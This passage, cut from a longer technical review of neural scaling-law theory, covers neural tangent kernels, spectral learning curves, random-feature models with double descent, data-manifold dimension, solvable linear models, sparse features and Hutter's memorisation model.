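If a wide network with m hidden units starts with its output f near 0, the kernel K rises by about 1/m during training. With 10,000 hidden units, K typically starts within 0.02 of 2 and then rises by about 0.0001.

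The same counting applies to larger networks. The output's derivative with respect to each output weight is of order 1/√m, where m is the width. If m weights each move by about 1/√m in a helpful direction, the output changes by about m × 1/√m × 1/√m = 1, which is enough to fit a label. The weights are of order 1, so their relative change vanishes as m grows, and so does the change in the features. Theorists call this the lazy regime. It depends on the 1/√m factor, and other ways of scaling the weights with width let the features continue to change as m grows.

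Jacot and colleagues proved that, as a fully connected network's width grows, its NTK tends to a fixed limit that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. For one hidden layer of rectified linear units, σ(z) = max(0, z), and inputs of length 1, the limit depends only on the angle between two inputs. With the normalisation that Arora and colleagues use, it is 2 for identical inputs, 0.94 at 60 degrees, 0.32 at a right angle and 0 for opposite inputs.

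The original proof took the layer widths to infinity one after another and covered a finite training time. Arora and colleagues proved a version for networks of large but finite width trained to the end, though the required width grows polynomially with the number of examples. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) states more generally that a wide network's test error is then close to that of its kernel, so theorists can study the kernel instead.

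Jacot and colleagues saw the same trend with width in experiments. When they trained four-layer networks for 200 steps, the NTK grew visibly at a width of 500 but hardly changed at 10,000. Its three largest eigenvalues on 512 MNIST digits were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first belongs to a nearly constant function, so the network should learn that function 42 times as fast as the second eigenfunction. When they set the second eigenfunction as the target, networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 approached it along increasingly straight paths, as the theory predicts.

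### From the kernel to the learning curve

The equations so far describe the error on the training examples. The test error also depends on how the inputs are distributed. Over that distribution, any kernel splits into eigenfunctions φ_i with eigenvalues λ_i:

K(x, x') = Σ_i λ_i·φ_i(x)·φ_i(x')

The eigenfunctions are uncorrelated and have mean square 1. They correspond to the directions of the covariance matrix in ordinary regression, and the eigenvalues form the spectrum. The target function is Σ_i v_i·φ_i(x), where v_i² is the target power in mode i. The aim is to find how much of each v_i the regression recovers from n examples.

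In *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) gave a formula for the average learning curve of kernel regression, building on Peter Sollich's work on Gaussian processes from around 2000. They derived it in two ways, by adding examples one at a time and by the replica method. In *The Eigenlearning Framework*, Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) gave a simpler derivation and a more readable form of the formula.

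Their version allows a ridge penalty δ, which discourages large weights and changes H^(-1) in the prediction to (H + δI)^(-1), where I is the identity matrix. Let φ_i also stand for the list of values of the i-th eigenfunction at the training inputs. The part of the labels that comes from mode i is v_i·φ_i, and the regression recovers this fraction of it:

g_i = λ_i·φ_i·(H + δI)^(-1)·φ_i

H itself contains mode i. A standard matrix identity separates it out and gives

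g_i = λ_i·q/(1 + λ_i·q), where q = φ_i·M^(-1)·φ_i

and M is H + δI without mode i. When there are many modes, leaving out one of them makes little difference, so q is about the same for every i. This step treats the eigenfunctions as if they were independent Gaussian variables, and it is the part that is not rigorous. With κ = 1/q, the learned fraction becomes

g_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ)

The regression thus learns nearly all of the modes with eigenvalues far above κ and almost nothing of those far below. To find κ, add up the fractions. Without a ridge they sum to exactly n, because the regression projects the target onto a space with n dimensions. A ridge takes away δ times the trace of (H + δI)^(-1), which is about δ/κ. Hence

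n = Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + κ) + δ/κ

Simon and colleagues describe this as a competition between modes for a fixed budget, to which each new example adds one unit. Increasing one eigenvalue helps its own mode at the expense of all the others, so no kernel learns every function well.

The test error adds up what is unlearned:

E = V·[Σ_i (1 − g_i)²·v_i² + ε²], where V = n/(n − Σ_i g_i²)

Here ε² is the variance of any label noise in the training and test sets. V is a variance factor, always above 1 when there is training data, that accounts for the effect of the particular sample drawn. In a finite sample the modes overlap by chance, so the regression fits part of one mode as if it were another.

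For the flats, the eigenvalues are 1.8 for size and 0.2 for layout. With one example, no noise and no ridge, the equation for κ reduces to κ² = 1.8 × 0.2, so κ = 0.6. The regression learns 1.8/2.4 = 75% of the size mode and 0.2/0.8 = 25% of the layout mode, and V is 2.67. Suppose the price has variance 1, so that always guessing the mean gives an error of 1. If price depends only on size, training on one flat lowers the error to 0.17. If it depends only on layout, the error rises to 1.5, because the regression attributes most of the observed price to size. Simon and colleagues show that every kernel produces such a rise in error for modes whose eigenvalues are small enough.

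### Exponents for power-law spectra

Now let λ_i = i^(-a) and v_i² = i^(-b), with no noise and no ridge. Both a and b must exceed 1 for the sums to be finite. Let k be the mode that the regression half learns, which means κ = k^(-a). The learned fraction of mode i is 1/(1 + (i/k)^a). Replacing the sum for n by an integral, with s = i/k, gives

n ≈ k·∫ ds/(1 + s^a), with s running from 0 to infinity

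The integral depends only on a, so k is proportional to n. For a = 1.5, the integral equals 2.42 and k is about 0.41·n. With 1,000 examples, the regression learns about 97% of mode 41, half of mode 414 and about 3% of mode 4,140. The variance factor approaches the constant a, so it does not affect the exponent.

The error has two parts. Modes beyond k are mostly unlearned, and their total power is

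Σ_{i>k} i^(-b) ≈ k^(-(b−1))/(b − 1)

Modes below k are mostly learned. The regression misses a fraction of about (i/k)^a of each, so together they add

k^(-2a)·Σ_{i<k} i^(2a−b)

If 2a is larger than b − 1, this sum grows as k^(2a−b+1), and the product falls as k^(-(b−1)), just like the first part. If 2a is smaller, the sum converges and the product falls more slowly, as k^(-2a). Since k is proportional to n, the scaling exponent is

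α_D = min(b − 1, 2a)

For a = 1.5 and b = 1.4, b − 1 = 0.4 is smaller than 2a = 3, so the error falls as n^(-0.4). Using a hundred times as much data reduces it by a factor of 100^0.4, or about 6.3. The exponent in this example does not depend on a, but the kernel still affects it by determining the eigenfunctions and their order, and therefore how quickly the target power falls.

Spigler, Geiger and Wyart had already proved an equivalent formula in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (2019) for the special case of inputs on a regular grid in d dimensions and a random target function. If the regression uses the Laplace kernel, e^(−distance/scale), and the target is as rough as a typical draw from a Gaussian process with that kernel, the exponent is 1/d. Kernel methods are therefore still subject to the curse of dimensionality when smoothness is all they can use.

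The exponent changes if the ridge δ is held fixed as the dataset grows. Once n is large, δ/κ dominates the equation for κ, so κ is about δ/n and k grows only as n^(1/a). Bordelon and colleagues showed that the exponent is then divided by a, which makes it 0.27 in the example. With δ = 0.01, the change occurs at around 10,000 examples.

### What label noise changes

Without a ridge, the regression fits the noise in every training label, and the noise term in the error is V·ε². For a power-law spectrum, V tends to a, so with a = 1.5 the learning curve flattens at 1.5·ε². Only ε² of this is irreducible. The other 0.5·ε² comes from fitting the noise, and more data does not remove it.

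A well-chosen ridge does remove it, by limiting the number of modes that the regression learns. If k is much smaller than n, V − 1 is proportional to k/n. When b − 1 is less than 2a, the error above ε² is then

A·k^(-(b−1)) + B·ε²·k/n

for some constants A and B. Learning more modes reduces the first term and increases the second. The best compromise has k proportional to n^(1/b), so the error above the floor falls as n^(-(b−1)/b). More generally, if r = min(b − 1, 2a) is the noiseless exponent, the noisy one is r/(1 + r).

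| Setting | Exponent | For a = 1.5, b = 1.4 | Error reduction from 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, no ridge | r | 0.40 | 6.3 times |
| No noise, fixed ridge, large n | r/a | 0.27 | 3.4 times |
| Noise, best ridge for each n | r/(1 + r) | 0.29 | 3.7 times |
| Noise, no ridge, large n | none | flat at 1.5·ε² | none |

Caponnetto and De Vito proved in 2007 that the noisy rate is the best possible in the worst case for targets with a finite kernel norm. This norm is the sum of v_i²/λ_i, and it is finite only if b is greater than a + 1. The noisy exponent is then above 1/2. Experimenters measure smaller exponents, which suggests that their targets are outside the class that the classical theorems cover.

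Cui and colleagues (2021) connected the noiseless and noisy regimes. When noise is weak, the learning curve first follows the noiseless exponent, then bends towards the noisy one once the error has fallen to about ε². If the noise variance is 1% of the target's and b is 1.4, the bend comes at around 100,000 examples. A single dataset can therefore show two slopes, and a fit to only the first will underestimate the error on larger datasets. Stopping training early also keeps the regression from fitting the weakest modes. Kramp, Lindner and Helias calculate how the best stopping time depends on the spectrum in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026).

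### Tests on synthetic data and images

Bordelon and colleagues first tested their formula on random inputs whose spectrum they could calculate. When the inputs have no preferred direction, the kernel has large groups of equal eigenvalues, and the theory predicts that test error falls in steps instead of following a power law. For a Gaussian kernel in 20 dimensions, the steps should come at about 20 and 210 examples. With a small ridge penalty, the measured error dropped sharply at both. They also trained a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units and a four-layer network with 500 per layer, and the formula for the infinite-width kernel matched the test errors of both.

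For real images, they calculated the eigenfunctions and target powers of a three-layer NTK from 8,000 MNIST digits, and the resulting curve agreed with both kernel regression and a trained network. The calculation also used the labels of the test images, so it checks the formula but doesn't forecast error before those labels are known. Simon and colleagues found similar agreement on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks with four hidden layers of 500 units. In one experiment they narrowed the network to 20 units, and the theory still worked well.

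Spigler and colleagues measured the exponent by training kernel methods to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST, and one group of five classes from the other five in CIFAR-10. They averaged each learning curve over 400 runs. The exponent was about 0.4 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. It was nearly the same for a Gaussian and a Laplace kernel, and for regression and classification.

To predict these values, they calculated the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix on a large sample and measured how much of the labels lay beyond the n-th eigenvector. The target powers fell with b = 1.36 for MNIST and 1.07 for CIFAR-10, which predicts exponents of 0.36 and 0.07 without fitting a learning curve. The MNIST prediction is close to the measured exponent. The small difference for CIFAR-10 means that halving the error takes about 20 times as much data at the predicted exponent as at the measured one.

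Spigler and colleagues also estimated the effective dimension of the image data from how quickly the distance between nearest neighbours shrinks as the dataset grows. They found about 15 dimensions for MNIST and about 35 for CIFAR-10. With these values, the measured exponents require a target function with only two or three derivatives, rather than the more than 150 needed if every pixel value counted as a dimension.

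Gaussian and Laplace kernels contain no information about network architecture. Arora and colleagues found an exact way to compute the NTK of an infinitely wide convolutional network, and compared it on the full CIFAR-10 dataset with finite networks of 1,024 channels per layer. They trained the finite networks without data augmentation or batch normalisation to match the theory as closely as possible. Half the networks used global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image before the last layer. The table gives test accuracies in percent.

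| Layers | Finite, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Finite, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97 | 64.47 | 63.81 | 70.47 |
| 4 | 60.20 | 65.52 | 80.93 | 75.93 |
| 6 | 64.11 | 66.03 | 83.75 | 76.73 |
| 11 | 69.48 | 65.90 | 82.92 | 77.43 |
| 21 | 75.57 | 64.09 | 83.30 | 77.08 |

The best kernel reached 77.43%, about 10 points above the previous record for a kernel chosen without looking at the training data. Pooling helped the kernels about as much as it helped many of the finite networks, so the NTK captures part of what makes an architecture good. Pooling probably affects the scaling exponent too. When Arora and colleagues increased the training set from 2,000 images to the full 50,000, the error of the 11-layer kernel fell with an average log-log slope of 0.23 with pooling and 0.16 without. Two points can't establish a power law, but the data and the task were the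 same with and without pooling.

However, increasing the depth from 3 to 21 layers without pooling raised the finite network's accuracy by almost 16 points and left the kernel's almost unchanged. With pooling, the kernel's accuracy was 5 to 7 points lower than the network's at every depth above 3. Both results show that real networks gain something from finite width that is lost in the infinite-width limit.

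### Kernels taken from trained networks

These comparisons mix the question of whether the formula describes regression on realistic features with the question of whether infinite width supplies the right features. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) separated the two in *More Than a Toy*. They calculated the NTK of ordinary finite ResNets (image classifiers with 18 to 101 layers), both with random weights and after training on ImageNet, and used it as a fixed kernel on new datasets.

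The pretrained kernels came close to the accuracy of fully fine-tuned networks. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, kernel regression had an error of 6.7%, against 4.3% for fine-tuning the whole network and 14.0% for retraining only the last layer. With a ResNet-101 on Food-101, a dataset of food photographs, the errors were 21.3%, 15.3% and 33.7% respectively.

Older bounds failed even for this linear model. For a randomly initialised ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the norm of the solution divided by √n rose with n while the test error fell. Nagarajan and Kolter had found the same failure in deep networks. Wei and colleagues conclude that the target is best thought of as having an infinite norm, which the small exponents also suggest.

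What did work was generalised cross-validation, an estimate that Craven and Wahba proposed in 1978. It follows from the formula for the learning curve. In that theory the training error equals the test error times (δ/(n·κ))², and the eigenvalues μ_i of the training matrix H supply κ. So

test error ≈ training error / [(1/n)·Σ_i δ/(δ + μ_i)]²

The right-hand side can be computed from the training set alone. If the bracket is 0.1, for example, the estimated test error is 100 times the training error. Wei and colleagues found the estimate accurate across many dataset sizes, ridges and tasks, for both random and pretrained kernels. They also proved that it converges to the true test error under weaker assumptions than Gaussian features. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, proved a learning-curve formula for Gaussian features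 and showed that it matches results on several real datasets, including some with features from trained networks.

Cross-validation gives the error at the present n, but extrapolating to larger n still requires the decay rates a and b. Wei and colleagues warn that the spectrum of a finite sample approaches the true one slowly, so a straight line through the measured eigenvalues can have the wrong slope. They developed better estimates of both rates and found that the two together, but not the spectrum alone, predict the exponent of ridge regression on real data. Training on ImageNet made the eigenvalues decay less favourably, yet the pretrained kernels performed better because more of the target lay in the leading modes. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) call this match between target and kernel task-model alignment.

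### Model size and changing features

For the first time, a theory could calculate an exponent from a deep network's architecture and a dataset without fitting it to learning curves, and the exponent could be well below 1/2. Part of the question remained open because b is measured from the labels. Spigler and colleagues say that what controls the target power remains unexplained.

The number of parameters N does not appear in the formula because the theory takes N to infinity. The theory therefore has no α_N, and widening an already very wide network should change nothing. To derive a scaling law for model size, theorists had to return to a finite number of features.

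The theory also lacks a kernel that changes during training. A fixed kernel can need an impractical number of examples to learn a simple rule. One such rule takes d on/off switches and outputs +1 or −1 depending on whether the number of switches that are on is even or odd. Simon and colleagues show that the NTK of any fully connected network needs at least 2^(d−1)·(1 − √E) examples to reach an error of E on this rule. For 21 switches and an error of 0.5, half the error of constant guessing, that is more than 300,000 of the 2.1 million possible inputs. Adding layers doesn't lower the bound, because it holds for every kernel that treats all directions of the input space alike. In the experiments with pretrained ResNets, the better kernel came from ordinary training on ImageNet, which did change the features, and the theory applies only after that training.

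## Random features with limited data and limited model size, 2019 to 2024

The theory of infinitely wide networks contains no model size. The random-feature model restores one by keeping only N of the infinitely many hidden units:

f(x) = a_1·σ(w_1·x) + … + a_N·σ(w_N·x)

The inner weights w_j are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the N output weights a_j. This is Neal's network with its first layer frozen, which makes it a regression on N fixed features. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced such models in 2007 as a randomised approximation to kernel methods. The kernel of the model is an average over the N units,

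K_N(x, x') = (1/N)·Σ_j σ(w_j·x)·σ(w_j·x')

and it approaches the infinite-width kernel as N grows, with an error of order 1/√N. With finite N, the model can represent only an N-dimensional space of functions, however many examples it trains on. Its test loss therefore depends on both n and N. In the lazy regime each parameter of a network supplies one feature, so N can also stand for the number of parameters.

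### The error peak at N = n

When the number of examples n is fixed and N increases, the test error can fall, rise and then fall again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described this pattern in 2019 and named it double descent. The error first falls because a larger model can express more of the target, then rises because the same data must determine more weights. It peaks when the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly, then falls again, often to below its first minimum. Classical statistics leads one to expect only the first fall and the rise, which form a U-shaped curve.

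For random features the peak is at N = n, and a short calculation shows why. N features can express only part of the target. Let s² be the variance of the rest. If the inputs are Gaussian and the features are linear, the rest is independent of the features, so for the regression it is the same as label noise. Fitting N weights to n noisy examples by least squares adds an error of s²·N/(n − N − 1), a standard result for n above N + 1. In total,

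test error = s²·(n − 1)/(n − N − 1)

With 100 features, the test error is 1.1·s² for 1,000 examples, 12·s² for 110 and 101·s² for 102. When there are as many features as examples, only one choice of weights fits the data exactly. If some combination of features hardly varies in the sample, that fit may give it a very large weight, which makes predictions for new inputs very inaccurate. With more features than examples, infinitely many choices fit the data, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest weights. Adding features allows smaller weights, so the error falls from its peak. A ridge penalty also reduces the error by preventing very large weights.

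Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, calculated the whole test-error curve for nonlinear features. Their inputs are random points on a sphere in d dimensions, and the target is a linear function with an optional random nonlinear part. The number of features N, the number of examples n and the dimension d go to infinity together in fixed proportions. The formula closely matched simulations that used rectified linear units, three examples per dimension and no label noise, including at the peak. With random features, the peak remains even when there is little or no label noise, whereas in the simplest linear regressions it comes entirely from label noise.

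They also found that the best ridge for each N removes the peak, so the error falls steadily as N grows. The error is lowest when N is far larger than n. If the linear part of the target is strong enough relative to the noise, the best ridge at that size is zero, because the features themselves act as a penalty. Two random inputs in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so with rectified linear units K_N is about 0.16 for two different training inputs but 0.50 for an input paired with itself. This excess on the diagonal of the kernel matrix acts roughly like a ridge.

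These curves are not scaling laws. The inputs have no preferred direction, and when n and N are proportional to d, the model learns only the linear part of the target. According to a related result that Mei and Montanari cite, learning the part of degree k takes at least about d^k features and d^k examples. With 1,000 input dimensions, the quadratic part would need at least about a million of each. The error falls in widely spaced steps, as it does in the kernel learning curves for inputs of this kind.

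### Four kinds of power law

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, classified power laws by which resource grows and which is plentiful.

| Regime | Growing | Condition | What falls | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-limited, data | n | n far above N | excess over the same model's loss with unlimited data | 1 |
| Variance-limited, size | width | N far above n | excess over the infinitely wide model's loss on the same data | 1 |
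| Resolution-limited, data | n | N far above n | the reducible loss itself | depends on the data |
| Resolution-limited, size | N | n far above N | the reducible loss itself | depends on the data |

The exponent of 1 follows from an expansion like the one for models with a fixed number of parameters. In a small model with plenty of data, the feature covariance measured on n examples differs from the true one by a random error δC, which has mean zero and is of order 1/√n. If the test loss is a smooth function of the covariance, the term linear in δC averages to zero over training sets, and the term in δC² is of order 1/n. The same argument applies to a wide model with little data, where the random quantity is the kernel K_N. Its error is of order 1/√N, so the excess loss is of order 1/N. In a deep network the number of parameters grows as the square of the width, so an exponent of 1 in width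 corresponds to an exponent of 1/2 in the number of parameters.

Bahri and colleagues confirmed this on real images. To test the data exponent, they trained networks of roughly 1,000 parameters on much larger datasets. To test the width exponent, they trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 to 11,585 units on 100 examples, and subtracted the loss of the linearised network. Both exponents were close to 1 for several datasets, architectures and loss functions. The result is general because it assumes almost nothing about the data, but for the same reason it can't explain the small exponents of large training runs. It describes how fast the loss approaches its plateau, while the height of the plateau falls at the resolution-limited rate.

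### The dimension of the data

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 that the resolution-limited exponent comes from the dimension of the data manifold, the surface within the input space on which real inputs lie. For example, photographs of a cup on a turntable, under a lamp of varying brightness, each have thousands of pixels, but the angle and the brightness determine each photograph completely, so the photographs form a two-dimensional surface.

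On a surface of d dimensions, the distance from a new input to the nearest of n training inputs is of order n^(-1/d). Halving the distance takes 2^d times as many examples. Suppose the network fits every training example and both the network and the target are smooth. Its error on the new input is then at most proportional to the distance, so the squared error falls at least as fast as n^(-2/d). If the network is as accurate as a good piecewise linear approximation, its error is proportional to the square of the distance, and the squared error to the fourth power:

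L ∝ n^(-4/d)

The law for model size has the same exponent if a network with N parameters can divide the surface into about N pieces and fit each one separately. Unlike Stone's rate, these laws assume labels without noise, and d is the dimension of the surface instead of the number of pixel values. An exponent of 0.1 corresponds to d = 40.

The dimension also shapes the spectrum of a kernel. If the surface is a d-dimensional torus and the kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs, the eigenfunctions are waves. There are about k^d waves with frequencies up to k, so the i-th wave has a frequency of about i^(1/d). For a kernel with t derivatives, the eigenvalue at frequency k is at most of order k^(-(d+t)). Substituting k = i^(1/d) gives

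λ_i of order i^(-(1 + t/d)) at most

For a kernel no smoother than this, a = 1 + t/d. Bahri and colleagues assume the target is a sum of all the features with random weights of the same typical size. This makes the target power proportional to the eigenvalues, so b = a, and the kernel formula min(b − 1, 2a) gives α_D = a − 1 = t/d.

They tested the 4/d rule on artificial data, where they could choose the dimension. A random "teacher" network with two hidden layers labelled points from a cube of 2 to 9 dimensions, and a "student" network twice as wide learned from them. The exponents closely matched 4/d, both for data and for model size. On standard image datasets, with a convolutional network and a Wide ResNet, they describe the relationship as "less clear". With the dimensions Spigler and colleagues estimated, 4/d is 0.27 for MNIST and 0.11 for CIFAR-10, against their measured 0.4 and 0.1,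 so the rule fits CIFAR-10 well but MNIST poorly. Part of the difficulty is that estimates of the dimension of real data are uncertain, and a small exponent is sensitive to them.

In other experiments, merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader ones did not visibly change the exponent, but adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images changed it strongly. This suggests that the exponent depends mainly on the inputs. Labels also matter, at least for fixed features. Bahri and colleagues found that the loss of kernel methods on CIFAR-10 images fell faster with labels from a random teacher than with the real labels. The condition b = a requires the labels to have roughly equal weights on all features. The real labels met this requirement only for the two best-performing sets of features, one of which came from a trained network. The assumption that led to a − 1 is therefore doubtful for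 fixed features in general.

### A model with both limits

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, set out to calculate the loss for any combination of N and n. They began with the spectra of real data. The eigenvalues of CIFAR-10 images roughly follow a power law from about the tenth onwards, but there are only 3,072 of them, one for each pixel value. Applying random rectified linear units to the pixels adds more eigenvalues, which linear combinations cannot do, and extends the power law to about the smaller of N and n.

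Nonlinear units are hard to analyse, so they built a linear model with the same behaviour.

1. Each input consists of M latent features, which are independent Gaussian variables with variances λ_i = i^(-a). M is very large.
2. The label is a weighted sum of all M latent features, with random weights of the same typical size. This again makes b equal to a.
3. The learner never sees the latent features. It sees N random mixtures of them.
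4. It fits the labels of n examples by ridge regression on these N mixtures.

The loss depends on two random matrices, one containing the training inputs and the other the mixing weights. The task is to average the loss over both.

### Replacing a random matrix by a fixed one

Analyses of random features with limited data and limited model size mainly use the deterministic equivalent, a fixed matrix that can replace a random one in the sums that determine the loss. This replacement works when the matrices are large, because the random errors in those sums average out.

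When the features are not random mixtures, ridge regression on a finite sample learns, on average, a fraction λ_i/(λ_i + κ) of direction i, where κ solves the same equation as in the kernel theory. If the sample covariance exactly matched the true covariance, the fraction would be λ_i/(λ_i + δ/n), where δ is the ridge. But the solution contains the inverse of the sample covariance, and inversion magnifies the directions that happen to vary too little in the sample. The correction is to use the true covariance with a larger ridge, which replaces δ/n with κ.

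For example, suppose there are 100 features of variance 1, 200 examples and δ = 20. Using the naive ridge, δ/n = 0.1, would predict that the regression learns 91% of each weight. The equation gives κ = 0.174, which means the regression learns only 85% on average. κ alone accounts for the effect of the sample's 20,000 random numbers on this average.

If the features are also random mixtures, one makes the replacement twice, first for the examples with the mixtures held fixed and then for the mixtures. Maloney and colleagues did both steps with diagrams from theoretical physics instead of the replica method. Mei and Montanari had earlier used rigorous random-matrix theory. They also showed that nonlinear random features have the same test error as suitably chosen Gaussian ones, so a theory of Gaussian features can also describe nonlinear ones. In 2024 Leonardo Defilippis and colleagues used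 deterministic equivalents to derive scaling laws for random-feature regression.

### The loss is set by the scarcer resource

With unlimited data, the only loss comes from having too few mixtures. The N mixtures capture a fraction λ_i/(λ_i + κ) of latent feature i, where

N = Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + κ)

This is the kernel equation without a ridge, with N in place of n. The variance that the mixtures miss is

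S(N) = Σ_i λ_i·κ/(λ_i + κ) = N·κ

For a power-law spectrum, the equation for N implies that the index k of the latent feature that the mixtures half capture is proportional to N, as in the kernel calculation. Since κ = k^(-a), κ is proportional to N^(-a), and S(N) is proportional to N·N^(-a) = N^(-(a−1)).

A finite dataset multiplies this by the factor found earlier, which is 1/(1 − N/n) for large N and n. Without a ridge or label noise, the loss is therefore

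L = S(N)/(1 − N/n) if N < n
L = S(n)/(1 − n/N) if N > n

The second line is the first with N and n exchanged. The training data form a table with one row per mixture and one column per example, and without noise, swapping the rows and columns doesn't change the loss, so both exponents equal a − 1. Bahri and colleagues had already noted this symmetry in linear models and seen it in practice. When they varied either the number of features taken from a pretrained image network or the number of CIFAR-10 examples, the two loss curves nearly coincided.

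With the best ridge for each pair of N and n, Maloney and colleagues found that a single expression describes their simulations:

L = L_0·(1/N + 1/n)^(a−1)

They did not derive this formula, which is the one Kaplan and colleagues had fitted to language models, with the two exponents set equal.

Suppose a = 1.3, with N = 10,000 features and n = 1,000,000 examples. The exponent is 0.3, and 1/N is 100 times as large as 1/n, so the number of features is the bottleneck.

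| Features N | Examples n | Loss relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.997 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.514 |
| 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.501 |

Ten times the data lowers the loss by 0.3%, while ten times the features roughly halves it. Increasing both lowers the loss by slightly more than the two separate gains combined. Videau and colleagues measured an interaction of the same sign in language models. Their replacement for Hoffmann's law reduces to the expression above, apart from the floor, if α = β = 1, A = B and k = a − 1.

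The ridge matters mainly when the number of features, N, is close to the number of examples, n. With 1,000 features and a = 1.3, going from 500 to 900 examples roughly quadruples the loss without a ridge but lowers it by 10% with the best ridge. Maloney and colleagues conclude that double descent is an artefact of poor regularisation near N = n, and that models with far more parameters than examples are less important than the theory of the time implied. In their formula, going from N = n to infinitely many features lowers the loss by 19%, and so does doubling both N and n. The best policy is to increase both in proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues made the same recommendation for language models, but this is only partial support because their rule is about dividing a compute budget, whereas this model assumes that training runs to completion and doesn't account for training time or the amount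 of computation.

### Where the power law ends

The power law requires both N and n to be well below M, the number of latent features. If N exceeds M, the mixtures determine every latent feature, and only the data can limit the loss. The loss then follows the power law in n until n approaches M, where it drops to zero in proportion to 1 − n/M. With noisy labels, some loss remains. Once N and n are both well above M, it falls as 1/n, because the problem has become classical regression with M unknown weights.

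Maloney and colleagues suggest that researchers could estimate M for language. For N and n below M, a better fit to their simulations is

L = L_0·[(1/N + 1/n)^(a−1) − (1/M)^(a−1)]

But real language also has an irreducible loss, which adds a second constant. A fit gives only the sum of the two, so it can't separate M from the irreducible loss unless the runs are large enough to show the final drop.

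In simulations, the distance between nearest neighbours fell as n^(-(a−1)/12), whatever the number of latent features M. The dimension d of the data manifold is therefore about 12/(a − 1), or 40 for a = 1.3, even if M is in the thousands. The latent features late in the list have so little variance that they barely affect distances, but the label depends on them, and learning them one after another produces the power law. Its exponent is 12/d, three times the value from the piecewise linear argument, so the dimension alone does not determine the exponent, even in solvable models.

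The data model of Maloney and colleagues does not explain why nonlinear features of real data are useful, because it gives the learner linear access to a very long list of features. In one experiment, they generated inputs of 784 numbers by mixing the model's latent features, then passed them through 20,000 random rectified linear units. The spectrum extended well beyond 784 eigenvalues, as it does for real images, but the loss stopped falling once there were more than about 784 examples. When they did the same with MNIST images of the digits 7 and 9, which also have 784 pixels, the loss continued to fall as a power law. Mixing the latent features down to 784 numbers destroys information about the label that random nonlinear units can't recover. Real images evidently keep this information in a form that nonlinear units can extract.

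### Rare features break the symmetry

Equal exponents for data and size also depend on every latent feature being present in every example. Many features of real data are absent most of the time. A rare medical term, for example, may appear in only a few documents but be very informative there. Sous and Winer (2026), in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, added this sparsity to the model by making latent feature i nonzero only with probability i^(-c) and scaling its size when present so that its variance is still i^(-a).

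With plenty of data, the change makes no difference. N mixtures still miss a variance of order N^(-(a−1)), so

α_N = a − 1

When data are scarce, a new bottleneck appears. Among n examples, feature i is present about n·i^(-c) times. Features beyond about i = n^(1/c) are probably never present, and nothing in the training data reveals their weights. The variance they contribute to new labels is

Σ_{i > n^(1/c)} i^(-a), which is of order n^(-(a−1)/c)

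For c above 1, this gives

α_D = (a − 1)/c

which is smaller than α_N. For c of at most 1, n examples reveal enough features for the old symmetry to hold. With c = 2, a million examples contain only about 1,770 different features. The peak in the loss moves as well, from N = n to the point where N equals the number of features that have appeared at least once.

The best use of computation shifts towards data. Sous and Winer take the cost of training to completion as N·n·min(N, n). For c = 2, the best number of examples grows as C^(1/2) and the best number of features as C^(1/4), where C is the compute budget.

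Simulations of the linear model agree with the predicted exponents, which for a = 3.3 and c = 2 are 2.3 for model size and 1.15 for data. Adding rectified linear units, which the theory does not cover, left the data exponent at about 1.2 but lowered the size exponent to about 1.5, the same value as for dense features. The size exponent is still larger, but by much less than the linear formula predicts. The derivation also leaves out label noise and the ridge penalty. Extending the theory in these directions needs new mathematics, because rare features are far from Gaussian and the usual deterministic equivalents do not apply to them.

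Measurements do not yet show whether this mechanism matters in language models. It can only make α_D smaller than α_N. Hoffmann's fit has a smaller α_D, but Kaplan's has a larger one, and the two exponents are almost equal in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues.

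## Models that memorise a countable list of features, 2021 to 2026

In Sous and Winer's model, part of the error comes from features that never appeared in the training data. Marcus Hutter derived learning curves from this effect alone in 2021. His learner just memorises its examples, so it errs only on new inputs. The possible inputs form a list that can be infinitely long. Later theorists replaced the inputs in this list with skills, facts or words, and added limits on memory and training time.

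### A learner that only recalls

Hutter represents each input by a whole number i, which could stand for a word. Input i comes up with probability θ_i, independently of earlier inputs, and always has the same label. The learner memorises every label it sees, so it makes errors only on inputs it has not seen before. If the list of inputs is infinite, there are infinitely many labels to learn, so the 1/n and n^(-1/2) laws for models with a fixed number of parameters do not apply.

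The probability that all n training examples miss input i is (1 − θ_i)^n, and the next input is i with probability θ_i. The expected error is therefore

E_n = Σ_i θ_i·(1 − θ_i)^n

Anne Chao had used an equivalent model in 1981 to estimate the probability of discovering a new species.

For small θ_i, the factor (1 − θ_i)^n is about e^(-nθ_i). It is close to 0 for inputs with probability well above 1/n, which the learner has almost certainly seen, and close to 1 for inputs with probability well below 1/n. So the error is roughly the total probability of all inputs with θ_i below 1/n.

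Now let the inputs follow a Zipf distribution, θ_i = z·i^(-(1+z)), where the factor z makes the probabilities add up to 1 when an integral replaces the sum. The input k with probability 1/n has

k ∝ n^(1/(1+z))

and the total probability of the inputs beyond it is about

k^(-z) ∝ n^(-z/(1+z))

The scaling exponent is therefore α_D = z/(1+z). Hutter also worked out the constant in front by integrating over all inputs:

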